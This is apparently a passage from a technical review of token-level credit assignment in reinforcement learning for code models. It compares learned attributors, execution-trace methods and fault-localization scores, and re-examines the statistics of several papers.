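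The weights do not have to average 1, so a diagnosis also changes the size of the update. Suppose Claude quotes L6 of the subsequence function, which contains 10 of the function's 100 tokens. The other 90 would normally count as related because they are in the same function. The total penalty is then 1.65 times as large as under plain GRPO, but L6's share of it rises only from 10% to 18%.

The method is more cautious than BoostAPR when a feature is missing. It instructs Claude to quote code only if existing code directly supports the diagnosis, and not to treat a possible place for an insertion as evidence of a defect. If the program cannot match any of the diagnoses to code, every token keeps a weight of 1.

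### Checks on the attributions

Wang and colleagues compared their reward model's marks with GPT-4o's, token by token. With GPT-4o's marks as the reference, the reward model identified poor tokens in code with 84% precision and 71% recall, and good tokens with 64% precision and 68% recall. In a stricter comparison of whole segments, 55% of the error-causing segments matched GPT-4o's exactly, and 79% overlapped by at least 90%.

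These figures measure how closely a small model's labels match a larger model's. If GPT-4o labels L7 of the subsequence function as the error, a reward model that also labels L7 gets a perfect score. GPT-4o is given the failing test when it labels, which should help, but it never changes the code it labels to check whether the result changes.

Three raters with relevant expertise also checked the reward model's output on 100 samples from each dataset. They judged whether the critique was accurate and whether the spans were correct and properly justified by the critique. They approved 94% of the samples for code, 86% for summaries, and 82% for question answering. The code result is encouraging because a person can often tell whether a short program is wrong and why.

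But the raters read a critique along with the spans, and a plausible critique can make a wrong location seem right. For example, the critique "L7 extends the subsequence even when two numbers are equal" would be true, but the fault is in L6. Their approval of the marked spans also gives little information about the poor code that the reward model leaves unmarked.

#### The BoostAPR label audit

*BoostAPR* reports a manual audit of the labels themselves, with 50 spans from each source:

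| Label source | Agreement with manual judgement |
|---|---|
| Stack trace with a failing assertion | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Function-level rule | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Uniform fallback | 47 of 50 (94%) |

The highest figure, for the fallback, is the least informative because the fallback applies to patches that never ran. Agreement there means only that the auditors saw no reason to single out a span. Weighting the three results by how often each source occurs gives an overall agreement of about 78%. The samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 69% to 90% for the assertion traces and 50% to 76% for the function-level rule. The audit covered only labels from failing patches and did not check the blanket positive labels for passing patches, which make up one side of every training pair.

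The trained attributor ranked a correct span first for 67.3% of held-out patches and in the top three for 84.1%. *BoostAPR* does not define a correct span for this evaluation. The held-out labels presumably come from the same rules, so the attributor could score well by reproducing the rules' mistakes. The 67.3% is also not comparable with the Top-1 figures for fault localizers, which choose among all the lines of a program. A patch may have only two or three edited spans, so a random choice could be right a third to a half of the time.

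Checking the spans against the project developers' fix would be unreliable here, because a bug often has more than one good fix. In BoostAPR's SWE-bench analysis, 41% of the patches that repaired a bug shared less than half of their tokens with the developers' version.

Diagnostic weighting has the weakest check. Its program confirms only that the quoted code exists, and nobody reports comparing the diagnoses with human judgements or known faults. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* acknowledges that linking a diagnosis to related code suggests the code is responsible but doesn't establish this by running an altered version. Claude's diagnoses also determine the reward, so a single misreading can both lower an application's score and direct the penalty to code that isn't at fault.

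### What attribution added to performance

Better results after training are indirect evidence that the attributions were useful. Text2Grad improved Llama 3.1 on four sets of Python problems: HumanEval, MBPP, and a version of each with more demanding tests. The table shows the average share of problems that the model solved at the first attempt:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | 61.1% |
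| PPO with one learned reward per program | 62.5% |
| PPO with a learned reward for each block of code | 60.3% |
| Text2Grad without reasoning before the labels | 59.2% |
| Text2Grad | 66.1% |

The full method beat ordinary PPO by 3.6 points on average, but the gain ranged from 5.8 points on the harder version of MBPP to only 0.6 on the harder version of HumanEval. It beat PPO by a similar margin with a second base model, Mistral 7B. Neither comparison includes a model that learned directly from test results with GRPO, the natural baseline for code.

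When GPT-4o marked spans without first explaining what was wrong, training on those marks left the model slightly worse than no training at all. The reward model had lower precision for poor tokens (75% instead of 84%) but higher recall (78% instead of 71%). Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more, because wrongly blamed code receives an update in the wrong direction, while missed code receives none. The result fits that argument, but GPT-4o's labels may also have been worse without the reasoning. Precision and recall would not show this, because they only measure agreement with the labels.

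Finer attribution alone is not enough either. In the PPO variant that rewards each block, GPT-4o labelled the blocks using test outcomes or execution traces. The model trained this way also performed worse than the untrained one, even though its reward model reproduced the labels fairly well.

#### How solid are BoostAPR's gains?

*BoostAPR* compares training with and without the line-level attributor, keeping the whole-patch reward in both cases:

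| Benchmark | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 Python bugs) | 38.3% | 40.7% | 2.4 points |
| Defects4J (835 Java bugs) | 19.2% | 24.8% | 5.6 points |
| HumanEval-Java (164 functions) | 79.4% | 84.5% | 5.1 points |
| QuixBugs (40 small programs) | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0 |

Most of BoostAPR's improvement over its base model comes from reinforcement learning with the whole-patch reward, which added 14.9 points on SWE-bench Verified. The attributor's contribution there is small enough for chance to matter. In one of three training runs, adding the attributor solved 30 new problems and lost 18 that the other model had solved. McNemar's test asks how surprising this split would be if gains and losses were equally likely:

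$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30-18)^2}{30+18} = 3.0$$

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.083, or 0.11 by an exact calculation. The paper reports 0.049, which does not appear to follow from its counts. Both recalculated values are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so this run alone does not establish a gain by that standard.

The other evidence is better. The averages over three runs varied by half a point or less. The attributor also added 2.2 and 2.7 points with two smaller base models, and 2.3 points when GRPO replaced PPO. Small gains across several conditions are unlikely to be luck. The gain on Defects4J is much larger, at about 47 additional bugs.

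It is less clear whether accurate blame produced the gains. Some evidence that it did comes from grouping the SWE-bench problems by the labels available for similar training examples. The attributor added 3.6 points where those examples had strong stack traces and 1.1 points where they had only function-level labels. But these gains amount to about 11 problems out of 312 and 2 out of 188. If problems in both groups changed outcome as often as in the run above, the 2.5-point difference would have a standard error of nearly 3 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

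Another experiment divided the reward more evenly across spans, which reduced the influence of the attributor's scores. The success rate fell to 38.6%, almost the same as without the attributor. This suggests that the scores carry useful information and that concentrating on edited lines does not explain the whole gain. Giving 80 hand-annotated labels five times the normal weight raised the rate by a further 1.4 points, to 42.1%. That is a difference of only seven problems, but an increase is what one would expect if wrong labels were limiting the attributor's performance.

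#### The effect of diagnostic weights

Diagnostic weighting produced the largest gain. On MiniAppBench, a benchmark of interactive web applications, the results were:

| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 26.85% |
| GRPO, reward of 1 only if the application meets every requirement | 27.00% |
| GRPO, graded reward | 33.00% |
| Graded reward, diagnosed code always penalised | 37.00% |
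| Graded reward with diagnostic weights | 41.25% |

The weights added 8.25 points to the graded reward. Each figure averages eight evaluation runs, which reduces the noise in measuring a trained model but not the variation between training runs. The benchmark applies its own scoring rules, so the gain does not come only from fitting the judge used in training. Compared with supervised training, the full method improved five of six kinds of application, but the pass rate for tools fell from 31.58% to 24.14%.

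The 37.00% comes from a variant that penalised code diagnosed as faulty in every output, including better-than-average ones. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* attributes the loss of 4.25 points to a conflict between this penalty and the comparison within the group. An above-average application may contain a flawed feature that the others lack, and penalising the flawed version can discourage the feature. False diagnoses could also explain the loss, because the variant penalises correct code in good applications whenever Claude misreads it. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

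Some of the 8.25-point gain could come from a change in the balance between penalties and rewards, rather than from knowing where the fault is. The weights increase the total penalty on below-average applications by up to a factor of three, but increase the reward for better ones by at most a fifth. This change could improve results whichever code the weights emphasise. Training with the same weights on randomly chosen spans of the same length would measure how much of the gain it explains.

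## Attribution taken directly from execution

Some training methods take evidence of where a program went wrong from its execution and apply it to the update, without training a model to attribute failures. This evidence has become more detailed. The earliest method used the line that crashed, and later ones used the lines that ran and the values the program computed.

### Error lines and unexecuted code

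Early reinforcement learning for code gave every token of a program the same reward. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) added a penalty for the line on which Python reports an error. This penalty applies to most exceptions, such as an undefined name or an index out of range. For a timeout or runaway recursion, *RLTF* penalizes the whole program, because no single line is clearly the cause. It adds no extra penalty for wrong indentation, which has too many possible causes.

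If the reported line contains $n$ of the program's $T$ tokens, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{line}} = 0.3\,\frac{T}{n}\sum_{t \in \text{line}} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which makes the line less likely. The factor $T/n$ gives a short line the same total penalty as a whole program, so each token of a line with 10 of 100 tokens receives ten times as much.

A program that runs to the end and returns a wrong answer raises no exception, so there is no line to penalize. The faulty `>=` in L6 of the subsequence function causes this kind of failure, and RLTF would treat all eight lines alike. When a program does crash, the line that raises the exception can be correct, which is also a problem for BoostAPR's stack-trace labels. If L1 were missing, for example, the line penalty would fall on L8, which is correct.

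The line penalty produced small gains on the 5,000 test problems of APPS, a collection of programming exercises and competition tasks. The share of problems solved rose from 1.37% to 1.41% at the first attempt, and from 3.50% to 3.67% with five attempts per problem. In a larger model, the full RLTF method made crashes rarer but wrong answers more common, because many programs that no longer crashed were still incorrect.

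*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses coverage instead of error messages. It gives a weight of 0 to every token that no test executed, on the grounds that code that never ran cannot have affected the reward. In one APPS solution, a test input executes only 75% of the code.

StepCoder combines this masking with a curriculum, in which the model first completes the end of a reference solution and then has to write more and more of it. Dou and colleagues tested both parts on APPS+, their cleaned version of APPS:

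| Training | Solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| PPO | 31.7% |
| PPO with masking | 34.6% |
| PPO with the curriculum | 35.5% |
| PPO with both | 36.1% |

Masking added 2.9 points to plain PPO but only 0.6 to the curriculum. Masking and the curriculum may partly solve the same problem, since both concentrate the update on less code.

Masking can't help when the tests execute the whole program. The five tests of the subsequence function run all eight lines between them, so every token keeps the same weight. StepCoder's mask also doesn't depend on which tests passed. Ochiai and the other coverage formulas use that information, but they still rank the correct L7 above the faulty L6. Separating those two lines requires information beyond which code ran.

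### Comparing a run with a correct one

EGCA, which Kumar and colleagues published in March 2026, gets the extra information from a correct reference solution. It runs the model's program alongside that solution and looks for the first point where the two behave differently.

Before that, it sorts the samples by how they fail:

| Type | Condition | Share of samples | Tokens that receive the advantage |
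|---|---|---|---|
| Error | does not compile, or crashes | 8% | the reported location |
| Constraint | breaks a structural rule or differs too much from the reference | 12% | all, equally |
| Logic | runs and resembles the reference, but fails a test | 35% | the first block that diverges |
| Correct | passes every test | 45% | all, equally |

A language model derives the structural rules, such as a required kind of loop or data structure, from the reference solution. EGCA adds these rules to the prompt so that more samples resemble the reference. A separate check compares the syntax trees and control flow of the two programs.

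For a logic failure, EGCA takes the first failing test and runs both programs on it. It divides the execution into blocks, about 12 per program on average, and records the program's state after each one. With $S_k$ for the state of the sampled program after block $k$ and $S_k^{\text{ref}}$ for that of the reference, the block to blame is

$$k^* = \min\{k : S_k \neq S_k^{\text{ref}}\}$$

If this block has $n$ tokens, each receives $A_i/n$ and every other token receives 0. In the notation used earlier, where the weights average 1, each token in the block has weight $T_i/n$.

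On the input [1, 3, 3, 5], the faulty and correct versions of the subsequence function first differ when they compare the two 3s, so EGCA puts the whole advantage on the code that contains that comparison. Comparing the two versions' executions lets EGCA do this with only one failing test.

Even here, the first difference does not automatically identify the line. The comparison in L6 changes no variable, so the variables first differ after L7 has written 3 into `dp[2]`. A record of variables alone would therefore point to L7, as coverage does. To identify L6, a method must either record the outcome of each comparison or work out that L6 caused the difference.

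EGCA uses a language model to turn a difference between traces into a location because, as Kumar and colleagues explain, matching the structure of the two programs is not enough. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters, reads the paired programs and traces and chooses the block. EGCA therefore still relies on a learned judgement, although it trains no attributor.

#### What the reference solution costs

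Many programming exercises come with a correct solution, but open-ended tasks do not. Scoring programs against a reference solution also favours those that resemble it. For example, a program can find the longest increasing subsequence with two nested loops, but it is faster to keep a list of the smallest possible last element for each length and use binary search on that list. If the rules derived from the reference required two nested loops, the faster program would break them, and EGCA would multiply its test score by 0 even though it is correct.

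Kumar and colleagues say that correct programs in their data rarely fail the similarity check, and suggest skipping the constraint checks for any program that passes all its tests. That would remove this problem, but a failing program that uses a different algorithm would still get uniform weights.

The order of the checks also discards useful evidence. If L1 is missing, the crash on the empty list counts as an error, and the advantage goes to the reported location in L8. A comparison with the reference would have shown that the two programs diverge at the start, where the reference returns 0 and the faulty program continues.

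Finally, the formula makes no exception for a positive advantage, so when a faulty program scores above its group's average, EGCA reinforces the bug.

#### How much the location mattered

Kumar and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder, with 6.7 billion parameters, on APPS+. They then repeated the training with the advantage in other places:

| Where the advantage goes | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
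| First divergence (EGCA) | 82.1% | 68.9% |
| Last divergence | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| Random executed block | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| All tokens equally (GRPO) | 79.0% | 67.4% |

The random block is a valuable control that diagnostic weighting lacked. It concentrates the advantage just as EGCA does, but usually in the wrong place, and it did about as well as uniform weights. This suggests that concentrating the advantage helps little unless the location is right. The random variant presumably also keeps the structural rules in the prompt. Separate baselines such as StepCoder did not have those rules, so comparisons with them are less informative.

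The differences are small, however. HumanEval has 164 problems, so EGCA's 3.1-point lead over GRPO is about five problems, and its 2.5-point lead over the random block is about four. A single score near 80% on that many problems has a standard error of about 3 points. The error of a difference can be smaller when both models attempt the same problems, but Kumar and colleagues don't report how many problems changed outcome, or any repeated training runs. EGCA also did best on MBPP, where the other three variants were within 0.4 points of each other. The results are consistent with the claim that accurate location helps, but they don't establish it.

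They also depend on the model that reads the traces:

| Model that chooses the block | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | 78.9% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 82.1% | 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.7% | 67.8% |

With the smallest model, EGCA did slightly worse than GRPO on both benchmarks, although the traces contained the same kind of evidence. The traces are therefore not enough without a model capable of interpreting them.

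The gains may therefore come from the reader's own programming knowledge, passed on through its choices. Kumar and colleagues argue against this because the trained model outscored the 1.5-billion-parameter reader by 8.2 points on HumanEval. But DeepSeek-Coder already led that reader by 7.9 points before training, so the comparison shows little. A variant that used the teacher model's critique directly as the reward provides a better argument. It reached only 76.3% on HumanEval, below the untrained model's 78.6%, so a language model's judgment was evidently not enough either, at least in that form.

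### Crediting code that worked

Action-Trace Credit, the method from *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, needs no reference solution because it follows successes instead of failures. The policy writes web pages, mostly browser games. An agent plays each game for up to eight turns, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judges from screenshots whether each action worked.

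During an action, the browser records which JavaScript functions are running and which function called which. If the action succeeds, the function doing the work has depth 0, its caller has depth 1, and so on outwards. For a token whose smallest depth is $d$, the weight before rescaling is

$$\tilde{w} = 1 + 0.5\,\text{sgn}(A_i)\,0.9^{d}$$

Code outside every successful trace has a weight of 1. A final step rescales the weights to average 1 over the page.

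Traced code made up about 23% of a page. If all of it had depth 0, the rescaled weights would be as follows:

| | Code behind successful actions | All other code |
|---|---|---|
| Page better than average | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Page worse than average | 0.56 | 1.13 |

When a page is bad, each token in its working functions therefore receives half the penalty of a token in the rest of its code. The method excludes failed actions because missing code may have caused the failure, and missing code cannot appear in any trace. Penalizing the functions that did run would then penalize code that was not at fault.

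Action-Trace Credit in effect uses only the passing tests in a coverage record. Passing tests lower a line's suspicion in Ochiai too, but Action-Trace Credit has no counterpart to the failing tests that raise it. Both methods are vulnerable to coincidental correctness, since a faulty function that runs during a successful action gets the same protection as a correct one. In the subsequence function, [1, 2, 3] passes and executes every line, so all the lines would have equal weights. On a bad page, Action-Trace Credit gives the larger penalty to a function that never ran, whereas StepCoder would give it none.

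Adding Action-Trace Credit raised the score for small games from 70.3 to 75.3 out of 100. On ordinary web pages, accuracy barely changed, from 56.8% to 56.9%, but training reached that level at about step 30 instead of step 70. Training without it took about 1.84 times as many steps to reach a comparable training reward.

If the weights reduce noise, they could plausibly speed up learning. The 5.2-point rise in the games' visual quality is harder to explain. It was slightly larger than the 5.0-point rise in how well the games worked, even though layout and styling leave no call stack and so get no direct credit from the method. The comparison appears to use only one training run per setting and has no variant with randomly chosen functions, so chance may account for part of the gain.

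Execution can also show the effect of each step in a long task. *RIPPLE* (2026) trains coding agents and runs a test after every operation that writes code, before later operations can obscure its effect. The method can then credit a sound decision to recover from a mistake when the run succeeds, without blaming that decision when the run fails. It can also blame an unsound decision, and it does not credit one merely because the run succeeded. As with token weights, this has no effect when every run in a group ends with the same reward.

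### Comparing passing and failing samples

A program that passes its tests can replace a reference solution. *Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) samples ten programs per problem, tests them, and pairs a passing program with a failing one. It then removes their shared prefix and suffix and treats what remains as the error-prone part. For two subsequence functions that differ only in a comparison operator, this leaves `>` in one and `>=` in the other.

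This comes close to measuring credit as defined earlier, which depends on what happens when the model continues from each alternative. When the model continued from the passing version of the error-prone part, 90% of the completed programs were correct, compared with 3% from the failing version.

The training method is a form of Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the better output of each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Doubling the weight of the error-prone part worked best, but the gain over equal weight was only 0.6 points on HumanEval with the more demanding tests. A weight of 5 cut the score on those tests from 87.8% to 76.8%, below the 84.1% the model scored before this training. The best weight may be different for GRPO, which uses a different loss function, but the result suggests that extreme weights can do harm even when the error has probably been located correctly.

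### Suspiciousness scores as token weights

A fault localizer could replace the attributor completely, with no reference solution and no language model. Let $\ell_t$ be the line that contains token $t$, and $s(\ell_t)$ its suspiciousness score. The weight is

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{T_i\; s(\ell_t)^{\kappa}}{\sum_{u=1}^{T_i} s(\ell_u)^{\kappa}}$$

The exponent $\kappa$ controls how sharply the weights favour the top of the ranking. With $\kappa = 0$ the result is GRPO, with $\kappa = 1$ the weights are proportional to the scores, and as $\kappa$ grows the advantage concentrates on the top-ranked line. Passing programs would keep uniform weights, as would any program whose lines all score 0. A reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise would be safer than the fraction of tests passed, because the fraction can give a failing program a positive advantage, which the weights would then concentrate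 on the bug.

Applied to the subsequence function, with lines of equal length and MUSE's negative scores set to 0, the formula divides the penalty like this:

| Scores | Exponent | Share on L6 (fault) | Most penalized correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 0 | 12.5% | every other line, 12.5% each |
| Ochiai on coverage | 1 | 13% | L7, 16% |
| | 4 | 15% | L7, 33% |
| Metallaxis | 1 | 34% | L4 and L7, 24% each |
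| | 4 | 64% | L4 and L7, 16% each |
| MUSE | 1 | 15% | L4, 85% |
| | 4 | 0.1% | L4, 99.9% |

A higher exponent helps only if the fault ranks first. Metallaxis ranks it first, so the fault's share of the penalty nearly doubles. With coverage, most of the extra penalty goes to L7, and with MUSE, almost all of it goes to L4. Since execution-based methods rank a faulty line first for only a minority of real bugs, a low exponent would be the safer starting point, although it makes coverage weights almost the same as GRPO's.

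#### What the scores would cost

Suppose training samples 16 programs per problem and each problem has 20 tests, about the average in APPS. Grading the samples for one problem takes 16 × 20 = 320 test runs. The same runs can record coverage, so Ochiai needs no further runs, although recording every line slows each one.

Mutation scores need many more runs. The eight lines of the subsequence function gave 14 mutants, so at that rate a program of about 29 lines would give 50. Testing 50 mutants of every sample takes another 16 × 50 × 20 = 16,000 runs per problem, fifty times as many as the grading.

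Most of these runs are avoidable. Passing samples need no analysis, and neither do groups in which every sample has the same reward. If about a third of the samples run but fail their tests, as in EGCA's training, six of the 16 need analysis, which takes 6,000 runs. Using a random 30% of the mutants would reduce this to 1,800, and Papadakis and Le Traon found that such sampling did not significantly reduce accuracy.

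If a run takes 50 milliseconds, 16,000 runs take 13 minutes of processor time and 1,800 take a minute and a half. For an update on 64 problems, the totals are about 14 hours and 1.6 hours, which can be split across the available processors. Some mutants will also loop forever unless a time limit stops them. With a one-second limit, each such run takes as long as 20 normal ones.

EGCA requires much less computation than mutation analysis. It traces two programs on one test and calls a language model once for each logic failure, and the whole method added 18% to training time. Mutation analysis would have to be considerably more accurate, or valuable for its independence from learned judgement, to justify the extra computation. Using fewer tests would reduce that computation but also make mutation analysis less informative. APPS+, the training dataset for both StepCoder and EGCA, has only about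 three tests per problem.

#### The nearest experiments

As of December 2026, no published training run appears to have weighted the tokens of a generated program by Ochiai or mutation scores. Researchers have used such scores in related ways. For example, *Automated Repair of C Programs Using Large Language Models* (2025) adds coverage-based scores to a repair model's prompt, which affects the answer to that prompt but not the model's parameters.

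Researchers have used mutation results to assign token credit in GRPO, but for models that write tests. In *Ockhamareto*, Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a short test suite for a given function. They run each suite on mutants of the function and credit each test with the mutants it is the first to detect. The trained model's suites detected 49.9% of the mutants with 2.6 tests on average, compared with 31.3% and 4.7 tests for the strongest earlier method. Part of the gain may come from a separate bonus for concise suites. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) also uses mutation-based reinforcement learning, and one of its credit rules penalizes test assertions that reject a correct alternative program.

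Computing credit for tests takes less computation than computing blame for program code. The function under test is fixed, so Huang and colleagues can prepare one set of mutants and reuse it for every sample. A fault localizer would have to mutate each failing program separately.

Their method of applying the credit could carry over, however. They add an offset to each token's advantage instead of multiplying it by a weight. With suspiciousness scores, the equivalent would be

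$$a_{i,t} = A_i - c\,\big(s(\ell_t) - \bar{s}_i\big)$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the program's average score per token and $c$ sets the strength. The average advantage stays at $A_i$, but the offset still has an effect when every sample fails and $A_i$ is zero. With Metallaxis and $c = 1$, L6 would then receive −0.64, and L4 and L7 −0.34 each. The drawback is that L2, L5 and L8 would receive +0.36 for no better reason than that the operators had nothing to change there. A failing program would earn rewards for code that nobody had checked.

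The best available evidence on how coverage scores behave on model-written code comes from a repair experiment in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026). Jha collected 488 failing programs from three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters and computed Ochiai scores for them. With the benchmarks' public tests, only 9.0% of the programs had a usable ranking, mainly because many passed all of those tests and failed only hidden ones. With a much larger suite, the share rose to 36.3%. In most of the remaining programs, the lines tied for first place made up more than 60% of the function.

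The larger suite better reflects training, where the tests that grade a program can also be used to locate its fault. Even with that suite, coverage would give almost uniform or otherwise unhelpful weights for nearly two thirds of the failing programs.

For the programs with a usable ranking, Jha had the models rewrite only the most suspicious lines. About 4% of these attempts produced a correct program, compared with 1% when the models rewrote an equally long span elsewhere. The difference was not statistically significant for any single model, but it suggests that the scores contain some information about where models make mistakes. Writing a new program succeeded more often, in 10% of attempts, partly because the models reproduced the removed lines word for word in almost half of the local repairs. This result counts against using coverage to guide local repair more than against using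 it to set weights, since a model in training writes a new program each time.

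## Testing a learned attribution against a fault localizer

A fault localizer that is too inaccurate to set token weights may still be useful for checking them. The attributor would select the span to blame, the localizer would rank the lines of the same failing program, and training would rely more on the attribution when the two agree. Agreement is stronger evidence that the attribution is correct when the localizer is more accurate and the two methods make the same mistake less often.

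### From spans to a verdict

The attributor selects a span of text and the localizer ranks lines, so the comparison starts by mapping the span to lines. This is easy for most code because every token has a position in the program's text. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* does the reverse, mapping faulty code to tokens. The comparison leaves out comments and blank lines because no test executes them. Patches are harder to handle because a span in *BoostAPR* can consist entirely of deleted lines, which a localizer can't score because they are no longer in the program that the tests run.

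Each candidate span then takes the highest suspiciousness score among its lines, and the check is whether the attributor's first choice is in the localizer's Top-N. The result decides how much of the localized update to keep. If the attributor gives a token the weight $w$, the adjusted weight is

$$w' = 1 + c\,(w - 1)$$

where $c$ lies between 0 and 1. The average weight stays at 1 for any $c$. One possible set of rules is:

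| Localizer's result | $c$ | Localized update |
|---|---|---|
| The blamed span is in the Top-N | 1 | keep |
| The span ranks lower, but a failing test executes it | 0.5 | weaken |
| No failing test executes the span | 0 | drop, leaving GRPO's uniform weights |

In the subsequence function, weakening an update that puts all the blame on L6 gives the softer weights described earlier, 5.5 and 0.5. When most lines tie, the localizer provides no evidence either way, and the update should keep the strength it would have without the check.

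The bottom row of the table is the most reliable, since code that never ran in a failing test is very unlikely to have caused the failure. It rarely applies to short functions, though, because the failing test often executes every line.

In the subsequence function, the fault is in L6, but Ochiai ranks L7 first. A Top-1 comparison with Ochiai therefore weakens the update when the attributor correctly selects L6 and keeps it at full strength when the attributor wrongly selects L7. A Top-3 comparison accepts L5, L6 or L7. Metallaxis ranks L6 first, so a Top-1 comparison with it gets both cases right.

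Better tests would make the comparison more informative. In *Automatically Learning a Precise Measurement for Fault Diagnosis Capability of Test Cases*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to select the tests most useful for localization. In a simplified bug from Defects4J, one failing test left six methods tied. Adding ten tests chosen by an older criterion still left the faulty method tied with two others. When the trained model chose the ten tests instead, Ochiai ranked the faulty method first. The older criterion measures only how well a test separates lines with identical coverage. The trained model also favours passing tests that execute much of the suspicious code, because each one lowers suspicion of more code.

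### What agreement is worth

Suppose a failing program has ten candidate spans and exactly one is faulty. The attributor picks the right one 67% of the time, about the rate of BoostAPR's attributor on held-out patches. The localizer is right 25% of the time, close to the 24% that *SemLoc* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports for Ochiai on the small algorithms in QuixBugs. These rates come from different tasks, so the result is only an illustration.

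Assume first that the errors are independent and spread evenly. The localizer then has the same 25% chance whether or not the attributor is right, and when both are wrong, they choose the same one of the nine correct spans a ninth of the time. The possible outcomes are:

| Attributor | Localizer | Probability | Same span? |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.67 × 0.25 = 16.75% | yes |
| right | wrong | 0.67 × 0.75 = 50.25% | no |
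| wrong | right | 0.33 × 0.25 = 8.25% | no |
| wrong | wrong | 0.33 × 0.75 × 1/9 = 2.75% | yes |
| wrong | wrong | 0.33 × 0.75 × 8/9 = 22% | no |

The attributor and the fault localizer agree in 16.75 + 2.75 = 19.5% of cases. The attributor is right in 16.75/19.5 of these, so agreement raises confidence in it from 67% to 86%. They disagree in the other 80.5% of cases, where the attributor is right 50.25/80.5 = 62% of the time.

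Agreement with the localizer is therefore good evidence that an attribution is right, but it is rare. Disagreement is weak evidence against an attribution, because the localizer is usually wrong in those cases. Dropping every unconfirmed attribution would remove 92% of the wrong ones, but also 75% of the right ones. This is a reason to weaken the update after a disagreement rather than drop it.

Comparing the attribution with the localizer's top three spans makes agreement more common but less informative. If those spans include the fault half of the time, a correct attribution agrees with the list in 50% of cases and an incorrect one in 28%. Agreement then occurs in 43% of all cases and raises confidence in the attribution to 79%, while disagreement lowers it to 58%.

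These figures also assume that the localizer produces a usable ranking. Even with the larger test suite, coverage produced a usable ranking for only 36% of the failing model-written programs that Jha collected. If the 25% accuracy applied to those programs, a Top-1 comparison would confirm about 7% of all attributions.

#### When both make the same mistake

Now suppose that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong span half of the time instead of a ninth. With $a$ for the attributor's accuracy, $b$ for the localizer's, and $s$ for the chance that two wrong choices coincide, the general formula is

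$$P(\text{attributor right} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)\,s}$$

With $s = 0.5$, this gives 0.1675/(0.1675 + 0.12375), or 58%, so agreement now lowers confidence. Disagreement raises it slightly, to 71%. A training method that kept the update after agreement and weakened it after disagreement would do the opposite of what the evidence supports.

The formula also shows where the turning point is. Agreement raises confidence only if

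$$s < \frac{b}{1-b}$$

which does not depend on the attributor's accuracy. For a localizer that is right 25% of the time, the limit is one third. The less accurate the localizer, the fewer shared errors the check can tolerate.

### Where shared errors come from

The place where a program crashes is an obvious candidate for the location of the fault. On the 90 crash faults in Defects4J, Zou and colleagues found stack traces more accurate than any other single method, but stack traces ranked a faulty line first for only 22% of those faults. Stack traces also supply most of the labels for BoostAPR's attributor, so a stack-trace localizer uses the same evidence. In the subsequence function with the missing empty check, the attributor and the localizer might both select L8, and their agreement would add no information.

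The problem remains even without stack traces. In the original function, a model that reads the code could attribute the failure to L7, where the fault takes effect, as coverage does. Mutation analysis is a better check here because it uses evidence that neither the model nor coverage uses.

Zou and colleagues offer some support for combining different kinds of evidence. Of the 55 pairs of methods they compared, only two had significantly correlated ranks, and both pairs came from within a single family. Ochiai and DStar were the most strongly correlated ($r^2 = 0.75$), so adding a second coverage formula provides little independent evidence. But each comparison excluded the bugs that neither method ranked in its top 100, where both had failed badly. The study also did not include a learned attributor, so $s$ remains unknown for a learned attributor paired with a fault localizer.

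A second language model would be more accurate than most localizers, but its mistakes may be less independent of the learned attribution's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

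If that 42% applied to ten code spans, and the second model were right half the time, agreement would raise confidence in the attributor from 67% to 83%. If errors were spread evenly, agreement would raise it to 95%. A fairly accurate second model can therefore be a useful check despite the shared errors, although this calculation assumes the models succeed independently. If both tend to succeed on the same programs, agreement on those programs raises confidence less.

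Asking the same model several times is a weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined sets of 50 answers to each question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a difficult science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found the same limitation in code review, where the task was to decide whether a Verilog circuit design met its specification. Taking the majority of five answers left the accuracy of three commercial models unchanged or slightly lower, because the five answers were identical for more than 90% of the designs.

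### Planting faults with known locations

Seeded faults provide a more direct test. An evaluator plants a fault in a correct program, runs the attributor on the faulty program, and compares its output with the fault's known location. Running a localizer on the same programs also gives $b$ and $s$, so the evaluator can measure the value of agreement instead of assuming it.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) describes how to build such a collection. A language model changes one line of a correct program, and the benchmark keeps the new version only if it fails a test. For a fault that spans several lines, the benchmark also tries every partial repair and rejects the fault if any of them passes, so every changed line must be repaired for the program to pass. The single-line collection has 5,751 programs with up to four separate faults each.

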